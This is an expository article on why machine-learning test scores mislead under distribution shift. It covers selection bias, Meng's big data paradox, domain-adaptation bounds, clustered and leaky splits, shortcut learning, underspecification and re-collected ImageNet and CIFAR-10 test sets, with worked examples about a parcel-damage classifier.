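On the wet test set, a model that forecasts about 50% too much light rain appears to forecast about 30% too little. This is because false alarms occur in dry weather, and the selection discards nearly all dry weather but keeps most of the occasions when rain fell, including those the model missed.

Metzl and colleagues corrected the scores by dividing each sequence's contribution by its chance of acceptance, so a dry sequence counted 250 times. The reweighted ratios match those from the uniform set almost exactly. Weights based on the satellite images alone could not have corrected the scores, because rain follows any given image more often in the wet collection than in reality, which means P(y | x) has changed.

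The wrong test set would also have led developers to choose the wrong setting for how strongly the forecast follows the satellite images. The team tried values of 1, 2 and 4. Most scores on the wet test set improved as the value rose to 4. On the uniform set, a value of 4 made the model forecast the heaviest rain across an area 6.5 times as large as observed, and the measures of whether it forecast the right amount of rain were best at 1. The reweighted scores from the wet set were also best at 1. Metzl and colleagues don't object to wet training data, which made their model better at locating rain, though its amounts matched reality somewhat less well.

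This is close to the most favourable case, since a computer selected the data by a written formula that gave every candidate some chance of inclusion. The team notes that the correction can't work for SEVIR, a popular dataset in the same field, because its compilers picked out certain weather events and gave others no chance of inclusion. The team's own two test sets have a similar limit. They cover only May to October, so no weighting of them could show how the model performs in a January snowstorm.

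### How little a large sample can be worth

The parcel company might hope that its large test set makes up for some bias in how it collected the photographs. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far a sample average can be from the average of the population it came from. Applied to error rates, it reads

error in the test − error in use = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

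The population is the N cases that the classifier handles in use, and f is the share of them in the test set. σ is the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for misclassified cases and 0 for the others. ρ is the correlation, over all N cases, between being in the test set and being misclassified. If collectors tend to pick cases that the classifier gets right, ρ is negative and the test error is lower than the error over all N cases.

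To derive the formula, let R be 1 for collected cases and 0 for the rest, and let G be 1 for misclassified cases. The average of G among the collected cases is the average of R × G over all cases, divided by f. Subtracting the overall average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and G, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), which gives the formula. The derivation uses only algebra on a finite list of cases, so it does not need the i.i.d. assumption, which Raginsky and Recht reject.

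Suppose the company's classifier handles a million parcels, and treat the 10,000 test photographs as belonging to that million. The error rate is 3% in the test and 14.1% in use, a difference of −0.111. With f = 0.01, the square root is 9.95, and σ is √(0.141 × 0.859) = 0.348. Solving for the correlation gives

ρ = −0.111 / (9.95 × 0.348) ≈ −0.03

In a simple random sample from a million cases, the correlation typically differs from zero by only about 0.001. A correlation of 0.03 is therefore large here, although most researchers would dismiss it as negligible. Meng shows that the error, measured in units of the standard error that a random sample would have, is ρ × √(N − 1), which in this case is 32.

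Meng also converts a biased sample into the size of random sample that would be equally accurate, in terms of average squared error. The formula is approximately

equivalent random sample = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

For the parcels it gives about 10. Checking ten parcels chosen at random from the full million would typically give an error rate that is off by about 11 points, and the test on 10,000 daylight photographs is off by about as much.

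Collecting more daylight photographs hardly helps. Suppose the company photographed all 700,000 daylight parcels. The test error would still be 3%, and the collection would still be only about as informative as a random sample of ten parcels. Yet the standard interval would shrink to ±0.04 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because more data make people more confident in a wrong answer. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a discussion on a statistics blog at Columbia University, attributes the paradox to error bars that show only the sampling error instead of the total error.

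Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey and the official results, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting that intention to the survey. With that correlation, reports from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election revealed the true result. Everyone in a sample has R = 1, so the sample alone contains no direct information about how collected and uncollected cases differ. He suggests borrowing estimates from similar past datasets. The company could measure ρ at one depot, by checking a random sample of parcels in use, and use it as a rough estimate for the next one. That works only if data collection at the next depot leaves out similar cases.

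### What learning theory can guarantee

Learning theorists study this problem under the name domain adaptation: a developer has labelled examples from one distribution, the source, and wants a classifier for another, the target. In the notation used here these are Q and P. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on the error in use of any classifier f in a given class:

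error under P ≤ error under Q + ½ d(Q, P) + λ

The middle term, ½ d, measures how different the inputs under P and Q are, relative to this class of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate under P and at some rate under Q, and ½ d is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that a single classifier in the class can achieve. It is small if one classifier could do well in both settings.

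To see why the limit holds, call that best joint classifier g. The error of f under P is at most the error of g under P plus the rate at which f and g disagree under P. This disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher than it is under Q. Under Q, f and g can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these bounds gives the formula.

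Suppose the parcel company's class of classifiers is flexible enough to contain two that agree on every daylight photograph and disagree on every night one. They never disagree under Q and disagree on 30% of cases under P, so ½ d is 0.3. The limit on the error in use is then 3% + 30% + λ, or at least 33%. Simple arithmetic already gave a worst case of 32.1%, by assuming that every night photograph is misclassified. The theorem therefore adds nothing when a whole condition is absent and the classifiers are this flexible.

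The limit is more informative when the two distributions overlap or when the class of classifiers is small. Ben-David and colleagues also show how to approximate a term like d from unlabelled data, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and measuring how well it does. But this requires unlabelled inputs from the target, and λ depends on target labels, which the company doesn't have. Because this is an upper limit, a large value doesn't mean that the classifier will fail.

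*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without labelled examples from the target, no algorithm can guarantee success by assuming only that P(y | x) is the same in both distributions and that the inputs are similar (small d). The same is true if the assumption of similar inputs is replaced by the assumption that one classifier would do well on both distributions (small λ).

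Their example for the pair with similar inputs uses closely spaced points on a line. The points alternate between the source, where every label is 0, and the target, where every label is 1. No point belongs to both, so no input has conflicting values of P(y | x). The classifiers in the example split the line at a single threshold, and any threshold leaves nearly the same share of source and target points on each side. Yet a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on nearly every target point.

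A missing condition is closer to the pair in which one classifier would do well on both. Take again two classifiers that agree by day and give opposite answers at night. Suppose that the first is always right in one world and the second is always right in another. The labelled daylight photographs are the same in both worlds, and so are any unlabelled night photographs. Because the data are the same, an algorithm must produce the same classifier in both worlds. That classifier's error rates at night in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it gets at least half of the night parcels wrong.

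Reweighting isn't a safe default either. The impossibility paper describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other. More recent methods instead train a neural network to represent source and target inputs the same way, in the hope that a rule learned on the source will also work on the target. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, gives a simple counterexample in which the representations match and the source error is low, but the classifier still fails on the target.

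All of these results concern guarantees, which must hold even in the unlikely case that dents look like dents by day and like intact cardboard at night. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines, and that the challenge is to find assumptions that a specialist in the subject could judge. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required may grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are much cheaper to collect. An engineer may have good reason to think that a classifier will cope with dim light, but that belief rests on knowledge of cameras, cardboard and how such classifiers learn, and a daylight test can't confirm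 it.

### Photographs that come in groups

So far we have treated the test photographs as independent draws from Q. In practice, depot staff would probably photograph many parcels in one session, with the same camera, weather and stack of boxes. If glare from a window causes the classifier to make an error on one photograph, it will probably cause errors on others from that session. The 10,000 photographs then form clusters, and the standard interval is too narrow.

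Suppose there are n photographs in sessions of m each. Let v be the variance of a single result, scored 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and let r be the correlation between the results of two photographs from the same session. Results from different sessions are independent. The variance of the test error is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of size v. Each photograph also has m − 1 companions in its session, which adds n(m − 1) covariances of size rv. So

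variance of the test error = (v / n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The part in square brackets is called the design effect. If r is 0, it equals 1 and the standard interval is correct. If r is 1, it equals m, and each session counts as a single photograph. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of examples.

If the company's 10,000 photographs come from 50 sessions of 200, and r is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The test set is worth about 478 independent photographs, and the interval widens from ±0.3 to ±1.5 points. Even a weak correlation has a large effect when sessions are long:

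| Correlation within a session (r) | Design effect | Effective examples | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | ±0.3 points |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | about 3,340 | ±0.6 points |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | about 478 | ±1.5 points |
| 0.5 | 100.5 | about 100 | ±3.4 points |

If r is 0.1, taking 400 photographs in each session instead of 200 would raise the effective number only from 478 to 489, and taking even more in the same 50 sessions could not raise it above 500. Doubling the number of sessions to 100 would double the effective number to about 957.

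Metzl and colleagues had the same problem with the weather. Their 122,644 test sequences include overlapping squares of the map and times only minutes apart, so they grouped the sequences into 27 week-long blocks. To see how much the scores varied, they drew 27 blocks at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every score each time. The interval for the ratio of 1.54 ran from 1.41 to 1.71, which is wide for a test set of that size.

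Clustering makes a test less precise, and correcting for it does not remove the bias that selection causes. If the 50 sessions are a fair sample of daylight sessions, the company's corrected interval of 95.5% to 98.5% describes daytime accuracy better than the uncorrected one, but it still excludes the 85.9% that the company will get in use.

### Random splits that put one source on both sides

Clusters do more harm when developers pool all the photographs and split them at random. If 80% of the pictures go into training and one of the eight photographs of the crushed box lands in the test set, the chance that the other seven do too is 0.2⁷, or about one in 78,000. Almost every such test picture therefore shows a box that also appears, labelled, in the training set. The classifier can get it right by recognising the box, its sticker or the floor beneath it, without having learned what damage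 looks like.

The leak from training to test raises the average, which the design effect doesn't account for because it describes only how much a fair average varies. Developers can avoid the leak by keeping each group, such as a session, a box or a person, entirely on one side of the split.

Metzl and colleagues split their data by year, training on 2015 to 2018 and testing on 2020, so no test sequence came from a storm that the model had seen in training. Data about people should usually be split by person. Suppose volunteers carry a smartphone while walking or climbing stairs, and a classifier has to identify the activity from the phone's motion sensors. If developers split the recordings at random, each person appears in both training and test data, and the test measures how well the classifier does on new recordings from people it was trained on. To learn how it does with a stranger,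 they have to keep all of that person's recordings out of training.

In medical diagnosis the danger is greater, because all of a patient's recordings usually have the same label. A program that recognises a patient's walk from the training data can also give the correct diagnosis, even if the walk has nothing to do with the disease.

Splitting by person can instead overstate the error to expect from a larger study. This can happen when people differ greatly and the study includes only a few, because the person left out may be unlike anyone in training. The best split also depends on the intended use. For a phone that learns its owner's movements and then tracks the same owner, it is suitable to split each person's recordings, preferably testing on the later ones. A system that a clinic uses to diagnose new patients needs a split by person.

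A split by source tests only the variation among the sources collected. If the parcel company holds out ten of its 50 sessions, it learns how the classifier does in a new daylight session, which is more than a random split would show. But it doesn't learn how the classifier does at night, because all ten sessions took place during the day. Some benchmarks hold out whole hospitals or regions, and they too can test only the differences present in the data collected.

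Information can leak between training and test sets through places as well as people, because neighbouring places resemble each other. Suppose researchers measure plots on the ground in a few areas, then train a model to estimate from satellite images how much wood a forest contains. If they split the plots at random, most test plots have a training plot nearby. The model can then do well on the test by learning what the forest is like around each measured plot, even if it has learned little that applies elsewhere. Testing on plots far from the training plots would reveal this.

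Distant test plots are the right choice if people will use the map for forest far from any measurement. But someone mapping a region may want to know the average error over all of it, including the parts close to measured plots, which may make up much of the region. Predicting only at distant locations is then harder than predicting across the whole region.

The most direct way to find that average is to measure new locations drawn at random from the whole region. The parcel company could do the same by having an inspector check a random sample of all the parcels that pass its cameras, including at night. If the accuracy is 85.9%, a sample of 500 parcels would estimate it to within about three percentage points.

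## What a classifier learns when a condition never varies

The parcel company's classifier classified 97% of parcels correctly in daylight but only 60% at night. Darkness doesn't change whether cardboard is bent, so the classifier had probably learned a rule that works only in daylight. A simplified version of the problem shows how this can happen without any fault in the training or test.

In this simplified example, each photograph has two features, x and z, which are either +1 or −1. x is +1 if an edge of the box is bent. Bent edges are the only kind of damage, so x always equals the correct label. z is +1 if there is a dark patch on the cardboard. In the depot's daylight, a bent edge always casts a shadow and nothing else does, so x and z agree in every collected photograph. At night, the lamps cast shadows on the boxes at random, so z is +1 half of the time whether or not the box is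 damaged. Damaged and undamaged boxes are equally common.

Suppose the classifier calculates a·x + b·z, where neither weight is negative and at least one is above zero, and answers "damaged" when the total is positive. In the collected data z = x, so the total is (a + b)·x, which always has the right sign. At night, z = −x in half of the cases. The total is then (a − b)·x, which has the right sign only if a is larger than b.

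| Rule | Weights (a, b) | Accuracy by day | Accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent edge only | 1, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Mostly bent edge | 0.6, 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Mostly dark patch | 0.4, 0.6 | 100% | 50% |
| Dark patch only | 0, 1 | 100% | 50% |

The company cannot tell these rules apart using daylight photographs, however many it collects. The light had no connection with damage, but because it never varied, shadows and bent edges always appeared together. The rules that depend mostly on the dark patch are called shortcuts because they predict the label in the collected data but fail when conditions change. Researchers use the word in several related senses, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that they still lack a single formal definition. The same arithmetic applies when the staff photograph damaged parcels on the claims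 desk, with z standing for the desk.

### Many rules with the same test score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers that do about equally well on held-out data. Because the procedure selects only for held-out performance, arbitrary details of training determine which of these classifiers it returns.

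One of their illustrations is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everybody is still susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D. The early data therefore determine that difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day. In this model the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, so the first pair gives a peak of 30% of the population and the second a peak of 4.5%. The share of people still susceptible is a condition that hardly varies in the early data, but the forecast depends on what happens when that share falls.

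In real genetic data, many variants occur together so regularly that either of two variants can stand in for the other, like x and z by day. D'Amour and colleagues trained 1,000 models on data from British people to predict pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of stand-ins. The models did about equally well on British people, but their errors varied much more on people from other backgrounds. A model's rank in the British group correlated only weakly with its rank in the other group (0.135).

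The team then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The team also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger image collection before its final training on ImageNet. They tested all the copies on the usual ImageNet test pictures, the same pictures with strong artificial corruptions, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

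| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On some corruptions, the copies differed more than ten times as much as they did on ordinary pictures. A copy's test score on ordinary pictures gave little indication of how it would handle corrupted pictures. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on about a quarter of ordinary pictures from the categories that ObjectNet also covers, and on about half of the ObjectNet pictures.

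A similar effect appeared in medical imaging when a camera was missing from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting point of the last stage. The copies' results varied more on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test. Even with only 287 test images from that camera, the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. Two of the copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on each of the four familiar cameras, but not on the unfamiliar one.

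The same researchers found this in text. They trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch with different random seeds, then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The similarity scores from all 100 resulting models correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also checked whether each model rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as more similar to one about a man or one about a woman. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, so how far a model relied on gender depended partly on the seed.

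The image results also show a limit of this explanation. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points, while the copies typically differed by only two or three. All 50 copies did badly, so chance differences between runs account for little of the loss. Varying the seed is a cautious test, as the team says, since it samples only a few of the classifiers that fit the data. But if training were equally likely to produce any of those classifiers, some copies should have done well. In terms of the parcel example, nearly every run seems to have relied mostly on the dark patch.

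### Why training often settles on the shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates a preference of this kind with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three features distinguished them: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. People automatically choose shape. A simple network with three fully connected layers learned position instead. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed.

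The result depends on the type of network as well as the pictures. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Every learning method has assumptions that make some rules easier to learn than others. When several rules fit the training data, those assumptions determine which one the classifier learns.

The parcel example shows one way this happens. A common training method, gradient descent, starts with both weights at or near zero and repeatedly changes each one in the direction that reduces the loss. For a total such as a·x + b·z, the change to each weight is proportional to the size of its feature. Suppose z is +3 or −3 because a dark patch covers many pixels, while x, the thin line of a bent edge, is still +1 or −1. Then b grows three times as fast as a and also multiplies a number three times as large, so the dark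 patch contributes nine times as much to the total as the bent edge. The classifier soon gets every daylight photograph right, and further training does little to change this balance.

So how much a feature influences the result depends on more than how well it predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity from its availability, meaning roughly how readily the network can extract and use it. A highly available feature can win even if it is sometimes wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a simple two-feature model. Let α be the share of examples in which the unreliable feature matches the label, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the unreliable and the reliable feature. What the model learns changes at the point where

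β_s × (2α − 1) = β_c

If the unreliable feature is three times as strong, that point comes when it matches the label in two thirds of the examples.

Networks can also rely on one feature over another because the rule based on it is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with images that joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck. There were 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Either half was enough, or nearly enough, to identify the class. A network given only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

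Four well-known types of network all reached 100% on the combined images. To find out which half the networks used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image chosen at random. Replacing the photographs hardly changed the networks' scores, even though many images now showed a zero with a truck. Replacing the digits left the scores unrelated to the correct class, which showed that the networks had ignored the cars and trucks.

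The team then made the simple feature less accurate than the alternatives. In an artificial dataset with 50 features, one separated the classes with a single threshold but could achieve only 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 could separate them perfectly, but the classes alternated in seven bands along its range, so a rule based on it needed several thresholds. Networks trained without the simple feature scored 100%, but those trained with it relied on it alone and scored about 95%. A held-out test would reveal this kind of loss only if somebody knew that a better result was possible.

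*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) similarly found that a network relied more on an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time than on a harder one that matched it 90% of the time. The harder feature required the network to combine several inputs, none of which was informative alone.

These datasets are artificial, and their designers chose the features to differ sharply in difficulty. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) provides some evidence from more natural images. It reports that networks often learn from a few broad, gradual patterns in an image in tasks where many finer details would predict the class better, although some networks relied on the finer details instead.

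In the digit-and-photograph task, Shah and colleagues measured what determined the networks' final answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the same task but ranked components inside the trained networks and treated the highest-ranked ones as the most important features. By that measure, the networks did attend to the photographs. A network may therefore have learned something useful that its answers do not reflect.

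The training algorithm also affects which features a classifier learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, with Muon, a newer one that learns different features at more similar rates. The researchers added a pixel to images of digits as a misleading clue. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent did better because it favoured the dominant feature, which was the digit. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better because it learned the digit as well. A preference for simple or prominent features is harmful only when the misleading feature is the simpler or more prominent one.

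### When more examples change the rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will abandon a shortcut. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A description consists of the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For N examples,

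total cost = L + N × d

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and d is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions require. An ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dark-patch rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs another 0.5 bits per photograph for corrections, because a few shadows in the collection are misleading. The bent-edge rule takes 10,000 bits to describe and needs 0.1 bits per photograph for corrections. The totals are equal when 9,000 = 0.4 × N, where N is the number of photographs, so N is 22,500. The bent-edge rule, which is the better one, has the smaller total only when the collection is larger than that. But if every shadow in the collection comes from a dent, the dark-patch rule needs no corrections. Its total then stays at 1,000 bits however many photographs the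 company adds, so the learner never switches to the bent-edge rule.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than five. The digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. As the training set grew, the networks switched from colour to shape. The team repeated such tests with different levels of noise and difficulty, and the predicted and actual training-set sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

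In another version, each image also carried a small watermark drawn from a pattern bank specific to its source. The watermarks predicted the label very well but were hard to learn. With a moderate number of examples, the networks relied on shape. With more, they switched to the watermarks, which would be useless on images from a new source. More data from the same sources can therefore lead a network away from a shortcut or towards one. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, but networks often blend them. The experiments also used ordinary digit images that had been altered to make the clues easy to control.

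### Cases from photographs and medicine

In the best-known natural example, most photographs of cows show them on grass, so grass is a good clue to the label "cow". Geirhos and colleagues describe work from the previous decade in which networks failed to recognise cows in unusual places such as a beach. A network could also describe a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Cows really do spend more time on grass than on beaches, so the people who collected the photographs made no mistake in the usual sense. The background is also a good clue in real use, unless someone needs the classifier to recognise cows in unusual places.

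In one case, a network learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scans. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, knowing the hospital let the network make a reasonable guess at the diagnosis.

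In an invented example, two hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays, and 80% of patients at the first have pneumonia, compared with 5% at the second. A program that guesses from the hospital alone, answering "pneumonia" for every scan from the first and "healthy" for every scan from the second, is right in 87.5% of cases. It is useless to a doctor at either hospital because it gives every patient there the same answer. Testing on a random split of the pooled scans wouldn't reveal this.

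Researchers reported similar findings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, review a 2020 study by Majeed and colleagues that applied 12 established networks to chest X-rays from three public databases and used heatmaps to show which parts of each image most influenced the answer. The networks classified all the examples reproduced in the review correctly, but only a few of the heatmaps centred on the lungs. Others highlighted areas outside the body or text printed on the X-ray. Heatmaps are an imperfect guide to how a network reaches its answer, but a correct diagnosis based on the margin of an image is hard to explain by medical content.

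Some clues that a classifier can use are invisible to people. Erukude and colleagues also describe an experiment on Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits taken under controlled conditions. Researchers cut a 20-by-20-pixel square from the top left corner of every portrait, which contained only blank background, and trained a network to identify the person from that square. The network was right about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing. With images from inside the digestive tract, accuracy from apparently empty corners was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These experiments show that the backgrounds contain enough information for a shortcut, but not that a network given the whole picture would use it.

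Sometimes a shortcut predicts the labels in the collected data better than the intended feature can, whereas in these examples the intended feature could in principle do at least as well. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The surgeons may have based their suspicion on information that the photograph doesn't contain. If so, a classifier that ignored the ink would score worse on the collected data than one that used it, and training for accuracy would favour the ink whatever the random seed. In use, the classifier would have no ink to rely on, because it would see the lesion before a doctor had marked it.

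### The story of the tanks

The most famous example of a shortcut, the army's tank detector that learned to recognise the time of day, probably never happened. *Dive into Deep Learning* retells the story. Gwern Branwen, an online essayist, collected many versions and looked for an original source. He concludes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the usual story is not true.

Versions of the tank story contradict one another. In some, the network had to find tanks hidden among trees; in others, it had to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. Depending on the version, it learned to detect clouds, the angle of the shadows or a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed. The error came to light either when the Pentagon ran its own tests or at a demonstration for military officials. People who tell the story cite one another or nobody. Branwen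 thinks it probably began in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin spoke up at a conference and asked a speculative question about early neural network research. The researchers had designed their dataset to avoid the problem.

In another popular example, a network meant to distinguish dogs from wolves learned to detect snow. Branwen points out that the researchers trained it badly on purpose, to see whether an explanation of its answers would help people notice the fault. People often retell the story as an accidental failure.

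He accepts that biased datasets are a real problem but thinks the tank story exaggerates it. The medical cases are better evidence than the legend of how serious the problem is, and they are less dramatic. The pneumonia network lost accuracy at new hospitals but still did better than guessing, while the tank detector in some versions of the story does no better than chance.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

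So far, the shortcuts have mostly been things a person could notice, such as grass, ink or a metal token. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary image collections also contain patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. They study adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a classifier fail. In their examples, a change too small for a person to notice turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

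"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × g(x) is above zero, so it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if it stays useful even when an opponent changes each image in the most damaging way allowed. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't penalize reliance on non-robust features.

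To show that such features are real, the team built a training set that looks wrongly labelled. For each picture, for example of a dog, they picked another class, such as "cat". They changed the pixels very slightly until an existing network classified the picture as a cat, then labelled it "cat", though to a person it was still obviously a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

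When the team had picked the new classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%; normal training gave 95.3%. The small changes were therefore more than meaningless noise that happened to fool one network, since the new network would have learned nothing of value from such noise. In a harsher version, all pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so relying on the visible shapes would consistently give the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% in the harsher version.

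Visible features may explain a little of the first result, since the changes could also have altered those features slightly. They can't explain the second result, because relying on them would have lowered the score. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they mention another researcher who constructed some that do not.

In the experiments on simplicity bias, networks ignored cars and trucks that any person would notice, while here they use patterns that no person can see. These findings are compatible if what is simple for a network differs from what is simple for people. In both cases, training has no built-in preference for the features that a person would consider relevant.

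A published reply to the paper argued that its main claim is a special case of what researchers on distribution shift already accepted, which is that models learn superficial patterns in the collected data and fail when those patterns change. An attacker who alters pixels is only one cause of such a change. The reply described networks trained on images that kept only their finest detail. The images looked uniformly grey to people, yet the networks classified them into the correct ImageNet category half of the time. The reply also warned that training a network to withstand tiny malicious changes can make it more sensitive to other conditions. In one test, such training reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. The MIT team behind the original paper agreed that the tiny changes they had studied were only a small part of what a classifier should withstand.

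In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which is less tidy than the pictures in most datasets. A leading vision system of the time could suggest only the word "material" for it. He counts the picture as an adversarial example, although he altered no pixels, because he deliberately looked for a setting that would confuse the system.

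The work on invisible patterns helps explain why collectors cannot find every omitted dimension by thinking about the task. Each camera has its own sharpening, noise and compression, so a pattern in the fine detail that accompanies dents in one camera's pictures might be absent from another's. The parcel company might reasonably ignore the camera model, since a dent looks the same to its staff in pictures from either camera. The diverging results for the unfamiliar retinal camera are consistent with such a difference in fine detail, though nobody in that study identified which patterns the networks had used.

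However, non-robust features are not evidence that a condition is missing from the data. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, these features predicted the label on ordinary test pictures from the same distribution and failed only when somebody tampered with them. A company could photograph its parcels at every hour and with every camera, and its classifier might still depend on details that an attacker could change. Conversely, a rule based on a visible feature such as a shadow can fail at night without any attacker.

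## What happens when a test set is collected again

Even when collectors try to keep everything the same, small differences in how they choose pictures can change a classifier's accuracy. Researchers can measure this effect by collecting a well-known test set a second time and running existing classifiers on the new pictures. If the old score applies beyond the original pictures, it should hold on a new set from the same source.

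Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Researchers had competed on both datasets for almost ten years, and the datasets' creators had documented their methods well.

The original CIFAR-10 pictures came from Tiny Images, so the team took new candidate pictures from the same collection and matched the original mix of keywords within each class. For ImageNet, the team searched Flickr again and kept only candidates uploaded at about the same time as the originals, because things like cars and mobile phones had since changed in appearance.

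Next, people checked the labels. The original CIFAR-10 team had paid students to do this, so two graduate students on the new team did it this time. For ImageNet, the new team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the crowd-work site the original project had used. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate pictures for one class and selected those that showed it. The instructions closely followed the original ones. The finished test sets had 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

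Every classifier was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The last column below shows each classifier's new error rate divided by its old one.

| Classifier | Old test set | New test set | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.8 times |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 2.5 times |
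| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 1.9 times |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1.6 times |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 1.5 times |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 1.3 times |

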